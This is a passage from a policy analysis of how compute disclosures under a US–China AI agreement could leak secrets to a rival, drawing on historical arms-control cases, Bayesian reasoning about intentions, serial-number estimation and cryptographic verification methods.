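Developers guard run data mainly against one another. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the information "could accelerate other AI developers." A competitor that knows which approach worked can skip the ones that failed, and it can plan its own release around a rival's if it knows the date.

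It is hard to say how long such data stays sensitive. In a comment that Mowshowitz reprints, Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy, suspected that the redacted evidence included Anthropic's loss figures. If he was right, Anthropic withheld the figures in early November and published them in early December. The data was still useful to competitors, but OpenAI had published its own curve in the meantime, and Anthropic wanted to influence how the industry would use the measure.

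### The 1988 agreement on missile launches

States have given advance notice of sensitive activities before. On May 31, 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other at least 24 hours before every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, giving the planned date, the launch area and the area where the warheads would land. They sent the notices through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, directly linked offices in Washington and Moscow. The agreement was meant to keep either side from mistaking a test for an attack.

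The agreement limited what a state had to disclose in each notice. A notice was valid for four days, and a state did not have to report canceling the launch or postponing it within that time. For a launch from a submarine, the state could name a sea or just a quarter of an ocean, which kept the submarine's position secret. Each state chose how large an impact area to announce, and did not have to disclose the type of missile, the number of warheads or the aim of the test. Three years later, the START treaty required the two sides to exchange recordings of the data that missiles transmitted in flight.

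A training-run declaration could be similarly vague, giving a three-month window instead of a start date, a region instead of a site, and a range of sizes instead of an exact figure. Naming only the region would protect a good deal, because it would hide which chips the developer relies on. Giving a three-month window would protect very little. In the invented forecast, it increases the margin of error for the start from 2 weeks to about 6, but the margin for the release only from 10 weeks to 11.

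The comparison fails first because training runs are harder to detect than missile launches. Both superpowers had satellites that could detect the heat of a launch, so they learned little from a notice beyond what they would have learned a day later anyway, and either would quickly have noticed a launch without one. No satellite can detect that a data center has begun to train a new model. A training-run declaration therefore reveals much more than a launch notice did, and a missing declaration is much harder to catch.

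A missile test barely changed the balance of forces on the day it took place, since it only used up a missile, but a successful training run produces a model that its owner can copy at once onto as many chips as it has. Daley argues that a regime that detects a forbidden run only after the model exists provides information rather than a warning, so he wants monitoring during the run.

Finally, a day's notice of a missile launch gave the other side time to reassure its forces and perhaps send a ship or aircraft to observe, but not to build a matching missile. In the invented example, the rival has 38 weeks between the declared start and the likely release, or more if the declaration comes early. In that time it could move chips from other work and carry out its own 90-day run.

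## What growth in compute says about intentions

One inventory shows a rival how large a state's compute stock is, and another a year later shows how fast it is growing. If China declared that it had tripled its stock in a year, officials in Washington would ask why. Beijing might want to dominate the United States, it might fear American dominance, or Chinese companies might just be meeting customer demand.

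Capability is what a state could do with its compute, and intention is what its leaders plan to do. Foreign officials can't observe intentions, so they infer them from what the state says and does. In a 1970 book, the political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished signals, which a state can send easily, from indices, according to the profile *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics*. An index is behavior that would take too many resources to fake, or that is too much a part of what the state is to be faked. A promise to use a data center only for commercial work is an easily sent signal. Daily use by thousands of paying customers is closer to an index, because a government would find it hard to fake.

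Statements about intentions can still matter when they are easy to make. Trager (2010) points out in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* that a state that comes to see another as hostile may arm, look for new allies or strike first. A government that announces hostile aims risks these responses, so its rivals have some reason to believe it. A friendly announcement carries no such risk and is easier to fake.

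An expensive action does not necessarily reveal a state's intentions. Yarhi-Milo (2013), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, gives the usual reason for ignoring cheap talk, which is that a state with benign intentions could say the same thing as easily as one with malign intentions. The same reasoning applies to an expensive action that both kinds of state would willingly pay for. AI data centers are extremely expensive, but building them reveals an aggressive aim only if a peaceful state would be less likely to do so.

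### Current growth rates

Much of the growth in American compute is public. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has been growing about threefold a year. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* and *AI data centers* give growth rates for chip sales and for the largest sites.

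| Measure | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's compute spending | 4-fold | 6 months |
| OpenAI's compute spending | 3-fold | 7–8 months |
| Computing power of the largest data center | 3.3-fold | 7 months |
| Computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter | 2.5-fold | 9 months |
| Electric power of the largest data center | 2.3-fold | 10 months |

Growth rates differ partly because they measure different things. The computing power of the largest site grows faster than its electricity supply because newer chips do more work per watt. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year in which computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so a rival that tracked only H100-equivalents would have missed much of the growth in agent capacity.

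Chinese officials can follow the American figures from public sources. TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026) reported in Chinese on November 10 that Anthropic had spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, or 58% of its revenue. About half of the spending was for short-term commitments, which cost considerably more than the same computing power under a multi-year contract. Epoch AI also publishes a list of large data centers, most of them American, with their owners, many of their users, and their expected capacities as far ahead as 2028.

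Huawei's chip roadmap, announced in 2025 and accelerated in September 2026, is the best public guide to China's future compute growth. Somala and Bye report that Huawei plans to make its chips seven times as powerful over two generations and to connect 8,192 of them in a single system. They expect US export controls to keep Huawei about four years behind Nvidia until 2030, both in the performance of its chips and in the total computing power it produces. A roadmap is weaker evidence of intentions than a finished factory, because it costs much less to announce and Huawei has customers to impress. But Washington can use it as a baseline. If verified inventories showed China adding compute much faster than the roadmap implied, Huawei might be doing better than planned, or China might be getting chips from somewhere else.

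### The case for reading growth as a bid for dominance

The argument for suspicion is that a state that keeps building after it has enough to defend itself must want something more. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis 1978) gives an example from January 1939, when Mussolini told Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, that Hitler was arming for defense. Chamberlain replied that Germany was already too strong for any combination of powers to attack successfully, and asked why it wanted more arms. By the same reasoning, Beijing could ask why the United States is still building at the rates in the table when, by published estimates, it already has five to sixteen times as much compute as China.

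Commercial demand is an obvious explanation for the growth in compute. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the largest cloud companies expected to spend nearly $700 billion in 2026 and still could not meet demand. Private investors are paying for much of the construction because they expect revenue from customers to repay them. According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), a group of them agreed to lend $34.5 billion for chips that Anthropic will lease. The chip designer Broadcom promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the loan if Anthropic stopped paying. Investors lent the other $4.5 billion without that protection, at 8.5% interest. They lent their own money after studying whether Anthropic's business could support the debt, which is better evidence of a commercial purpose than any government statement.

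Growth in compute isn't conclusive evidence of intentions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) describes purchase and lease commitments worth more than 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. A simpler explanation than state support is that Anthropic expects its revenue to keep growing, as it did from about $9 billion a year at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion by May. But a suspicious official might conclude that no company would commit to so much unless it expected its government to back it. Whatever the reason for buying the chips, a government could later take them over for military work.

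Fear can also lead a state to expand its compute quickly. Jervis describes a security dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but the same navy could threaten any country with a coast, colonies or overseas trade. A state that buys chips because it is afraid of falling behind makes its rival afraid of the same thing, and the rival buys more chips. Each side then sees growth in the other's compute that its own purchases helped to cause, and Jervis notes that states tend to underestimate how much they menace others.

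The security dilemma is mildest when observers can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. That is hard with compute, because a state can use the same chips to find software flaws and then either repair or exploit them. How strongly a state reacts also depends on how much harm it expects if it misjudges its rival. Some American officials opposed a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb because they thought the United States would be safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead for a while. Supporters of the program thought that a Soviet lead would almost certainly be a catastrophe. Officials who think the same about a rival's lead in AI won't wait for good evidence of its intentions before they respond to growth in its compute.

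### Comparing growth with what a state builds

Bayes' rule shows how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. Suppose a rival is 30% sure that a state has an aggressive aim, *A*, meaning that it wants a lead large enough to coerce others. After evidence *E*, its belief should be

P(A | E) = P(A) × P(E | A) / [P(A) × P(E | A) + P(not A) × P(E | not A)]

where P(E | A) is how likely the evidence would be if the aim were aggressive, and P(E | not A) is how likely it would be otherwise. All the probabilities here are invented.

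An aggressive state would probably triple its compute in a year, so the rival gives this a probability of 0.8. But a state that has growing companies or fears its neighbors would probably do so too, and the rival gives that a probability of 0.7. If the rival sees the compute triple, its belief that the state is aggressive rises from 30% to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.49), or about 33%.

Suppose the rival instead learns of a data center that is hardened to survive an attack, run by the state itself, and closed to outside customers. Jervis observes that a new railway or port alarms other states more if it has no commercial value, because the builder can then want it only for military reasons. The rival thinks an aggressive state would build such a data center with probability 0.4, and any other state with probability 0.05. Its belief that the state is aggressive rises from 30% to 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.035),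 or about 77%. The site might be a tiny part of the state's compute, but an aggressive state is eight times as likely as any other to build it, and only 1.14 times as likely to triple its stock.

A rival learns more about a state's intentions from the composition of its compute growth than from the rate, as long as business or fear would also produce that rate. Tenfold growth in a year would be stronger evidence of an aggressive aim. If such growth had a probability of 0.1 under an aggressive aim and 0.02 otherwise, a rival that had put the chance of an aggressive aim at about 30% would raise it to 68%.

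A rival could easily misread a state's intentions, because the 77% depends heavily on the 0.05. Fortifications are Jervis's clearest example of a defensive weapon, since they can't be used to invade anyone. A state that expects an attack on its data centers has a strong reason to put one underground and keep foreigners out of it. If the rival decided that a state without aggressive aims would build such a site with probability 0.3, its belief would rise only to 36%. But hardening doesn't prove innocence. In 1936, the German foreign minister said that once Germany had fortified its western border, the countries of Central Europe would see that France could no longer come to their aid.

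On the original figures, inspections that found no such site would lower the rival's belief from 30% to 21%. A state with peaceful aims may therefore gain from showing who owns and uses its chips, as well as how many it has. But this can be dangerous. *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma* argues that a state often has to make itself more vulnerable to prove that it wants only security.

The calculation also assumes that officials weigh evidence consistently, and Yarhi-Milo's research suggests that they often don't. She studied more than 30,000 documents on how British officials judged Nazi Germany and how American officials judged the Soviet Union under Presidents Carter and Reagan. Intelligence agencies had spent years learning to count weapons, and they relied heavily on those counts. Political leaders paid more attention to vivid information, such as their impressions of foreign leaders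 they had met, and interpreted it in light of what they already believed. A verified inventory might therefore change an intelligence agency's view of China's intentions without changing a president's. For example, a long list of customers will not reassure an official who assumes that commercial data centers are a cover for military ones.

### The naval scare of 1909

In early 1909, the British government became convinced that Germany was secretly speeding up its construction of dreadnoughts, the most powerful battleships of the time. Seligmann shows in *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare* that the Admiralty, which ran the navy, had better information than historians had supposed but drew the wrong conclusions from it.

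The Admiralty had been watching German industry for years. British naval attachés toured the shipyards and saw huge new workshops at Krupp, which made the navy's heavy guns and their mountings. Guns and mountings took longer to make than a ship's hull, so Krupp's capacity seemed to set the limit on German shipbuilding. By July 1908, the director of naval intelligence thought Germany could start eight or nine battleships a year, while the Admiralty had recently put Britain's maximum at six. Nobody panicked yet, because Germany had given no sign that it meant to use all this capacity.

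In October 1908, a Berlin newspaper reported that the German navy had already assigned two battleships that it was not due to order until the following April. The British attaché confirmed the story. The Admiralty then turned to Trevor Dawson, an arms company executive who often gathered information for it. The Schichau shipyard in Danzig refused to let Dawson in, so he walked out on the ice in front of it and saw that work on a large battleship had already begun. Nickel went into armor and heavy guns, and Dawson also reported that Krupp was buying about as much of it for half a year as all the main British arms firms used in a full year.

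The Admiralty had expected Germany to have 13 dreadnoughts by the spring of 1912. It now predicted 17 and thought 21 were possible, against 18 for Britain. Its senior admirals threatened to resign if the government ignored them, and the public took up the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait." After months of argument, the cabinet approved a large building program, but Germany turned out to have ten dreadnoughts in the spring of 1912.

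The Admiralty was right about the early contracts. Admiral Tirpitz, who ran the German naval program, admitted them in March 1909 and said the German navy had wanted a better price. He also said the shipbuilder Schichau had started early to avoid dismissing workers. Philip Dumas, the previous British attaché, later claimed to have told the Admiralty in August 1908, before the scare began, that the Germans were acting almost entirely for business reasons. A letter that Admiral Fisher, the head of the British navy, wrote ten days after meeting Dumas supports this claim, since it mentions a shortage of work in German dockyards.

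German yards started early but still took 36 to 40 months to complete a large warship, partly because the navy kept changing its designs and partly because the only supplier of armor plate was usually late. The Admiralty had studied the most impressive parts of German industry and overlooked the slowest. A rival could make the same mistake with AI by counting a state's new chips and overlooking a shortage of electricity to run them.

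Seligmann thinks the Admiralty probably assumed the worst out of prudence. Tirpitz had always denied ordering ships ahead of schedule, and after the Admiralty caught him doing so, it gave little weight to his assurance that they would not be finished early. "The fact is we must have a large margin against lying!" Fisher wrote. The British government questioned the German ambassador directly, as the historian Woodward records, but it feared that Germany might stockpile materials and take Britain by surprise. Germans, in turn, were afraid of an imminent British attack, according to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online.

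Inspections might not have calmed the British. An inspector at Danzig would have confirmed that Schichau had begun the battleship early, and the early start was what alarmed the Admiralty. The delivery dates for its armor would have been far more reassuring, because they would have shown that the ship could not be ready ahead of time.

### The end of the missile gap

Half a century later, American officials feared a "missile gap," in which the Soviet Union would have many more intercontinental missiles than the United States. In 1959, American intelligence projected that the Soviets would have 140 to 200 of them on launchers by mid-1961. *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), a secret September estimate that the State Department has since published, put the number of launchers at 10 to 25.

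The published text omits most of the discussion of sources, but satellites were a major one. The first successful American spy satellites, called Corona, began operating in August 1960. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, photographs from such satellites showed launch sites and the number and type of launchers. Analysts knew what to look for because the sites closely resembled installations at the Soviet test ranges. Many of the suspected sites turned out to have no intercontinental missiles.

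Soviet leaders had encouraged the American mistake. According to the September 1961 estimate, their propaganda had carefully created an image of great strength in intercontinental missiles. Such propaganda was easy to produce, but a launch complex, with its buildings and support equipment, was hard to hide or fake.

The Soviet Union had been building missiles quickly, but most of them could not reach the United States. The same evidence confirmed that it had about 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, mostly aimed at Europe. Anyone who knew only that Soviet missile production was high could have misjudged which countries the missiles threatened.

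The new evidence did much less to change American views of Soviet intentions. The analysts thought that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to build only a few of their cumbersome first missiles and wait for a better model, so they did not take the small force as a sign of restraint. They still believed that the Soviets wanted several hundred launchers as soon as practicable, and predicted 75 to 125 by mid-1963. The head of Air Force intelligence rejected even the new count, believing that the Soviets already had about 50 launchers and would have about 250 by mid-1963. Satellites had narrowed the dispute over numbers, but officials still had to guess why the Soviets had so few launchers and how long that would last.

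### Departures from the trend

A rival that knows the normal rate of growth in compute will notice when a state departs from it. An unexplained slowdown is particularly hard to interpret. The state might be short of money or electricity, or it might be waiting for better chips, as the Soviets waited for better missiles. Chinese companies have a reason to wait now that Huawei has brought forward its next chips. But the state might be sending new chips to sites it has not declared.

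A rival could test the last possibility by comparing inventories with the output of chip factories. If the factories slow down too, the cause is probably economic. Epoch AI notes that the world already spends nearly $1 trillion a year on AI infrastructure, so spending can't keep accelerating without dramatic changes in the economy. If the factories keep shipping chips while the declared stock stops growing, someone must be exporting the chips, storing them or hiding them. Public data is too incomplete for this test, because Epoch AI's tracker of individual sites covers only about 44% of the world's AI compute.

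The record for the largest data center may soon provide a harmless example of an apparent slowdown. Epoch AI's June 2026 list shows Colossus 2 reaching 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July, and no larger site until October 2027, when a Google data center called Goodnight should reach 2 million. If the record had kept doubling every seven months, it would be 4 to 5 million by then. An official in Beijing who watched only the record might conclude that the United States had slowed down or was hiding something. But the list also shows three other American sites reaching about a million H100-equivalents by mid-November 2026, so American compute can keep growing while the record stays the same. The list may also be missing large projects that their owners have not announced.

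Sudden increases can also have ordinary causes. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom's shipments of the AI chips it makes with Google doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. That is more than two-thirds of ChinaTalk's central estimate for China's entire stock. If a state reported such a jump just before signing an agreement, its rival might think it was preparing to cheat, even if the companies had only moved to a more powerful chip.

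A limit on compute would itself cause a rush to buy chips. Suppose two states agree in January to freeze their stocks in July. Each has six months to buy as many chips as it can, and even a peaceful state would want to do so, because its stock might stay frozen for years. A rush is therefore weak evidence of aggression, though it could still frighten the other state into rushing too. There would be less time for a rush if the freeze took effect on the day it was announced, or if it capped stocks at their level on an earlier date.

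Some chips that arrive during those months would come from earlier deals rather than a rush. The investors paying for Anthropic's chips will release the money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, and expect to have paid out around $24 billion by summer 2027. If Washington and Beijing announced a freeze early in 2027, those deliveries would look like a last-minute build-up, but the contracts would show that Anthropic had arranged them in 2026.

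The contracts would be most convincing if Beijing saw them before the chips arrived. Tirpitz explained Germany's early battleship orders only after the Admiralty had found out about them, so his explanation sounded like an excuse even though it was true.

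## What repeated and combined reports reveal together

A rival that receives a report every month can compare each one with earlier reports and with what it has learned elsewhere. A single report already allows some collateral inference, meaning conclusions about things the data was not meant to show, but a series allows much more because the rival can also study what changed between reports.

Two reports can reveal a figure that neither contains. Suppose a state declares 900,000 H100-equivalents in one province, and a separate report lists 820,000 held by commercial firms there. The difference shows that non-commercial owners hold 80,000, including any held by the armed forces, which neither report mentions. More ordinary data can be combined in the same way. *Private Proofs of When and Where* (2026) cites an investigation which found that presidential bodyguards had exposed the movements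 of heads of state by using the fitness app Strava. Anyone who knows whom a bodyguard protects can guess from the location of a morning run where the president is staying. Xie and Li (2026), in *OCELOT*, describe the same problem for AI agents that handle personal files. Releases that look innocuous individually can reveal a secret when combined, and the recipients may pool what they have.

Daley applies this reasoning to compute. A sequence of aggregate reports may show the timing of a laboratory's experiments, and a record of outages may show how reliable a state's computing is. A rival could combine these with data on power consumption, satellite images, hiring and publications to estimate when the next model is due, or how quickly the state could mobilize its compute in an emergency.

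The rival can also keep the data, so Daley argues that a state must consider what better AI might later find in it. Once a laboratory releases a model, the rival can also look back through the data for the burst of activity that probably produced the model and see how long the later work took. In the invented forecast for a declared run, reinforcement learning and other later training were the largest source of error, at 8 weeks either way. If several past releases let the rival cut that error to 3 weeks, the margin for the release date would fall from 10 weeks to about 6, even though no declaration had described the later training.

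This complicates the security requirement in Coe and Vaynman's model, which limits how much a state can safely reveal. A state might judge the first year's reports harmless and still find that five years of them reveal too much. Some of the old data will be out of date by then, but data about a laboratory's habits may stay accurate longer than data about its chips.

### Estimating a total from serial numbers

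Inspectors who check only a sample of chips may learn how many exist. Statisticians call this the German tank problem, after Allied estimates of German tank production in the Second World War. Suppose a factory numbers its products 1, 2, 3 and so on up to an unknown total *N*. An observer sees *k* of them at random, and the highest number is *m*. The standard estimate is

N ≈ m + m/k − 1

A sample of *k* numbers whose highest is *m* leaves *m* − *k* unseen numbers below *m*. These fall into *k* gaps with an average length of *m*/*k* − 1. The gap between *m* and the true total should be about as long, so the formula adds one average gap to *m*.

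Suppose inspectors visit data centers to confirm that the chips are of the declared model, and they note five serial numbers: 112,480, 305,020, 498,760, 731,350 and 850,000. The estimated total is 850,000 + 850,000/5 − 1, or about 1.02 million chips. The total can't be below 850,000, and a 95% confidence interval runs from there up to 850,000 × 20^(1/5), or about 1.55 million.

The interval narrows quickly as the sample grows. Its upper bound is 2.7 times the lower bound with three chips, but only 3% above it with a hundred. The three-chip ratio is about the same as in ChinaTalk's range for China's whole stock, although serial numbers are used to estimate something different, which is how many chips of one model a factory has made, including any exported. Huawei's output is one of the least certain parts of public estimates of Chinese compute, and a hundred serial numbers might be enough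 to estimate it closely.

Ruggles and Brodie published the wartime results in 1947. They compared monthly estimates based on serial numbers with conventional intelligence estimates and German production records.

| Month | German records | Serial-number estimate | Conventional intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1940 | 122 | 169 | 1,000 |
| June 1941 | 271 | 244 | 1,550 |
| August 1942 | 342 | 327 | 1,550 |

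The serial-number estimate for June 1940 was almost 40% too high, but conventional intelligence was wrong by a factor of eight. The analysts relied mainly on gearboxes, whose numbers ran in two unbroken sequences. For the Panther tank, they examined the 64 road wheels of just two vehicles and worked out how many molds the Germans were using. British wheel makers told them how many wheels that many molds could produce. From this they estimated that Germany made 270 Panthers in February 1944, and German records later showed 276.

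Serial numbers also helped the Allies estimate how many factories there were, how important each one was and how long tanks took to reach the front. Chip inspectors could similarly compare a chip's production date with the date it went into service. A long delay would suggest that the state was short of buildings or electricity. The method doesn't require captured equipment. In the 1980s, some Americans had access to the production line of Israel's Merkava tank. The output was classified, but they could estimate it from the serial numbers.

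The formula fails if the sample isn't random. For example, the chips in a new data center may all come from one batch, in which case their serial numbers indicate roughly how many chips the factory had made by that date, not how many exist now. A state could also defeat the formula by giving each chip a random identifier from a much larger range. Inspectors could still check each identifier against a sealed list, but they couldn't use the highest one to estimate how many chips exist.

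Random identifiers hide the total number of chips less well when inspectors make repeated visits. Inspectors can estimate the total by comparing samples from different visits, as biologists do to count fish in a lake. Suppose they record 1,000 identifiers at random on one visit and another 1,000 on the next, and ten chips appear in both samples. About 1% of the second sample was also in the first, so the first sample was probably about 1% of all the chips, which means there are about 100,000.

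### The same data by the week and by the month

How much a series of reports reveals depends on how detailed the state makes them. For example, a hypothetical site with 100,000 H100-equivalents might report the percentage of its chip-hours used over one quarter.

| Weeks | Weekly reports (%) | Monthly report (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 62, 58, 63, 60 | 61 |
| 5–8 | 25, 95, 96, 48 | 66 |
| 9–13 | 95, 96, 94, 59, 60 | 81 |

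A rival with the weekly figures would probably guess that the operator cleared other work off the machines in week 5, began a large training run in week 6, lost half of week 8 to a fault and finished the run in week 11. If the busy chips averaged 40% of their top speed, they did about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in those six weeks. The monthly figures look more like steadily rising demand.

But the weekly figures are also better for checking compliance. If the agreement requires a declaration for any run above 10²⁶ FLOP, an inspector who sees the weekly figures will ask about weeks 6 to 11. The monthly figures give the inspector no particular reason to ask, because the roughly 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP they show for the quarter could include an undeclared run or consist entirely of small jobs. Monthly reports would be enough for an agreement that limited only the total computation in a quarter, so the parties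 have to know which rule they are checking before they can choose a reporting frequency.

Less precise figures would protect very little here. Rounding to the nearest 10% would hide only small differences, such as the one between 58% in week 2 and 63% in week 3. The run and the fault would both still be visible because they changed the site's activity so much.

A six-month reporting delay would keep the rival from learning about the run while it was under way. But if the laboratory started large runs every five months, the rival could still predict the next one from old data. The delay would also deprive the monitor of warning, since the operator could have finished and copied the model months before the data arrived.

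Aggregation works better as long as outsiders can't track the individual sites. If the state reported one weekly average for ten sites of equal size, the jump of about 35 points at this site would move the average by only 3.5, and ordinary variation at the other nine could easily hide it. But a rival that could track those nine by other means would subtract them to isolate this site. The same is true of capacity totals. Outsiders already track many large American data centers individually, so a combined American total would probably hide less about any remaining site than a Chinese total would.

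### How much a yes or no gives away

If a state answers only yes-or-no questions instead of reporting figures, a monitor who chooses the questions can still recover a figure quickly. ChinaTalk's range for China's stock is 1.8 to 4.8 million H100-equivalents. The monitor could ask whether the stock is above 3.3 million, the midpoint, and then ask about the midpoint of whichever half remains. Ten answers would reduce the width of the range from 3 million to about 3,000.

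The audit system in *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) has to deal with this problem. An AI auditor runs inside a trusted execution environment, a part of a computer designed to keep even the machine's operator from seeing or changing what happens there. The auditor examines the owner's private files and answers the outside party with true, false, unsure or error. Rowstron tried the system on the code behind 21 computer science papers, checking five properties of each, such as whether the code implemented the system the paper described. The audit system distinguished a paper's own code from code that belonged to a different paper.

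Rowstron limits the number of questions because a hostile questioner could extract a secret one bit at a time. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. An answer chosen from four options reveals at most 2 bits, so 40 such answers reveal at most 80 bits, far too few to reconstruct a 256-bit encryption key or the contents of an AI model.

The figures a rival state wants contain much less information than a model's contents. Nine yes-or-no answers can identify the day in a given year when a training run started, because they can distinguish 512 days. A monitor with 40 questions could learn a state's compute stock to within 3,000 H100-equivalents and the start dates of three training runs, with three questions left over. A cap on the number of questions that protects a model's contents does little to protect a training schedule, so the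 two governments would have to agree on the questions as well as their number.

Fixed questions leak much less. *ZK-SR117* (2026), a design for checking banks' lending models, notes that *T* reports on *k* pass-or-fail rules reveal at most *T* × *k* bits. Weekly reports on five rules would therefore reveal at most 260 bits a year. But a rival learns little from an answer it expected. If it is 99% sure of a pass on each rule every week, each answer carries about 0.08 bits on average, and a year of reports carries about 21. A monitor who can choose each question based on the last answer can get nearly a full bit from each one.

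### Proving compliance without showing the data

Daley wants monitoring to have what he calls filterability, the ability to separate evidence of compliance from the secrets around it. The inspected state must be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and disclosed, rather than rely on inspectors' promises to ignore what they shouldn't see. Before the system is used, a technical body would specify what each monitoring device can reveal, then test how much leaks when monitors ask repeatedly and combine the answers with other data.

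Daley cites recent work that measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks. He does not think this work shows that leakage could be filtered out across a whole monitoring system that faces a hostile state. Success at separate tasks is weak evidence of what someone could infer by combining the results.

Harack (2026) is more optimistic in *AI Verification*, arguing that the United States and China could check each other's compliance "without having to spill their secrets." Both sides would inspect a program, and one state would then run it on its own private data. The other would receive only the result and proof that the right program had run on the right data. Harack sees an advantage over human inspectors because they remember what they see, while engineers can write a program that keeps only what the task requires. OpenMined, a nonprofit, has demonstrated the approach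 with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. They inspected the code together and ran it on private data from more than one organization.

The monitor still needs to know that the data is genuine. Harack's solution uses cryptographic commitments. While a state's chips run, equipment records a hash of the data, a short fingerprint that identifies the data without revealing it. Later, the state brings the original data to a neutral data center that both sides oversee. If its hash matches the recorded one, nobody has altered the data. The agreed checks then run inside the center, and only the result comes out. The monitor can keep its tests secret too, since a state that knew them could train a model to pass them.

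Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose taking the hashes from every data cable that enters or leaves a data center. Simple optical splitters would copy the signal, so neither side would have to trust a processor made by the other. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a related design in which auditors rerun the recorded work to check it and compare the results.

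Petrie and colleagues propose FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee), a design that pairs each AI chip with a secure processor to monitor it. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, explain that this processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory or control which other chips it connects to. The processor could also compare the chip's memory with the declared work and report only whether they matched. A sealed enclosure might destroy the chip if it detected tampering. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

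### What remains unproven against a state

All this hardware would sit in the territory of the state it monitors. That state could spend years and a large budget studying it, and so could the rival that wants to read the secrets inside. Harack thinks confidential computing, the trusted execution environment in recent Nvidia chips, is probably good enough for commercial models. But he thinks it would be foolhardy to rely on it against a determined United States or China, because its makers never designed it to resist a great power.

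Scher and Thiergart had similar doubts about existing chips in 2024 and judged that most of the methods they reviewed needed years of research. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still classifies this use of AI chips as requiring research and development. The fuller study behind Harack's article, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), concluded that with a serious effort, states could verify rules for AI data centers within a few years.

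Advances in zero-knowledge proofs would remove some of the dependence on hardware. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a claim is true without revealing anything else. A state might use one to show that a run stayed below 10²⁶ FLOP without giving its size. But the claim itself can reveal a secret. *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (2026) warns that if only one system could satisfy a public claim, anyone who can check the proof could in principle reconstruct that system. In a compute agreement, a proof that a site holds exactly 81,000 H100-equivalents would reveal everything the operator wanted to hide, while a proof that it holds fewer than 200,000 would reveal much less.

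Even a proof's arrival time can depend on the secret data behind it. Rowstron suggests making an auditor take the same time over every answer, for instance 20 minutes.

Some checks can't be zero-knowledge at all. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) studies claims that depend on an outside source, such as a laboratory test or an expert's judgment. In its example, someone claims to know a row of all zeros in an enormous table of random zeros and ones, and the row's label is the secret. A cheat could pick any row, pretend that its entries are all zeros, and send exactly the messages an honest person would send. The checker can catch the cheat only by looking at that row in the real table, but if the claim is true, looking there reveals the secret.

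Compliance checks also often depend on outside sources, such as a reviewer who judges whether a project counts as capabilities research or a meter that measures a site's electricity. Chiesa and colleagues show that if each outside answer carries a cryptographic signature, the state can prove, without revealing the answers, that it holds signed ones that support its claim. The signer still sees the questions, and both sides must trust it to sign only true answers. Washington and Beijing would therefore have to agree on who builds the meter and who employs the reviewer.

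Research has also progressed on reports about shares and distributions, which could include how a state divides its compute. *Verification of Statistical Properties* (2026) finds that existing protocols for checking such claims leak considerable information, and proves that zero-knowledge versions are possible for some of them. In one version with several participants, none learns anything extra about the others' data, which could suit competing laboratories.

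Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem, because they would need to confirm that a warhead is real before a state dismantles it, without learning its design. In 1989, American and Soviet scientists tested detection methods for verification on a Soviet warhead in the Black Sea. The publications that followed revealed some of the information that later verification methods try to protect. According to *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification* (2026), they are probably still the most precise public information on how a real nuclear weapon is built.

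A newer approach compares each warhead with a "golden copy" that inspectors already trust. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) reports that researchers have demonstrated a version in which a foil physically encrypts the measurement. The new design also replaces the digital electronics, which both sides would otherwise have to authenticate. Scientists at the China Institute of Atomic Energy have also worked on a zero-knowledge method. These results are encouraging, but inspectors can measure a warhead once, whereas a data center produces new data every second for years.

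No proof can control what a rival learns outside the agreed channels. If satellites show a site's cooling towers running at full power in a month when the site passes its compliance check, the rival learns that the site was busy with permitted work. Daley expects better AI analysis to make such inferences easier, which may lead the inspected state to disclose less. The monitor then doubts compliance more and asks for more access, so a monitor's greater technical ability can make an agreement less likely.

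## Which disclosures a rival could use in a conflict

Much of what a rival could infer from compliance data would interest its analysts without helping its armed forces. Information is militarily decisive if it lets a rival take an action that it could not otherwise take and that could change the outcome of a conflict. A disclosed fact is decisive only if it is new to the rival, the rival can act on it, and it stays true long enough for the action to succeed.

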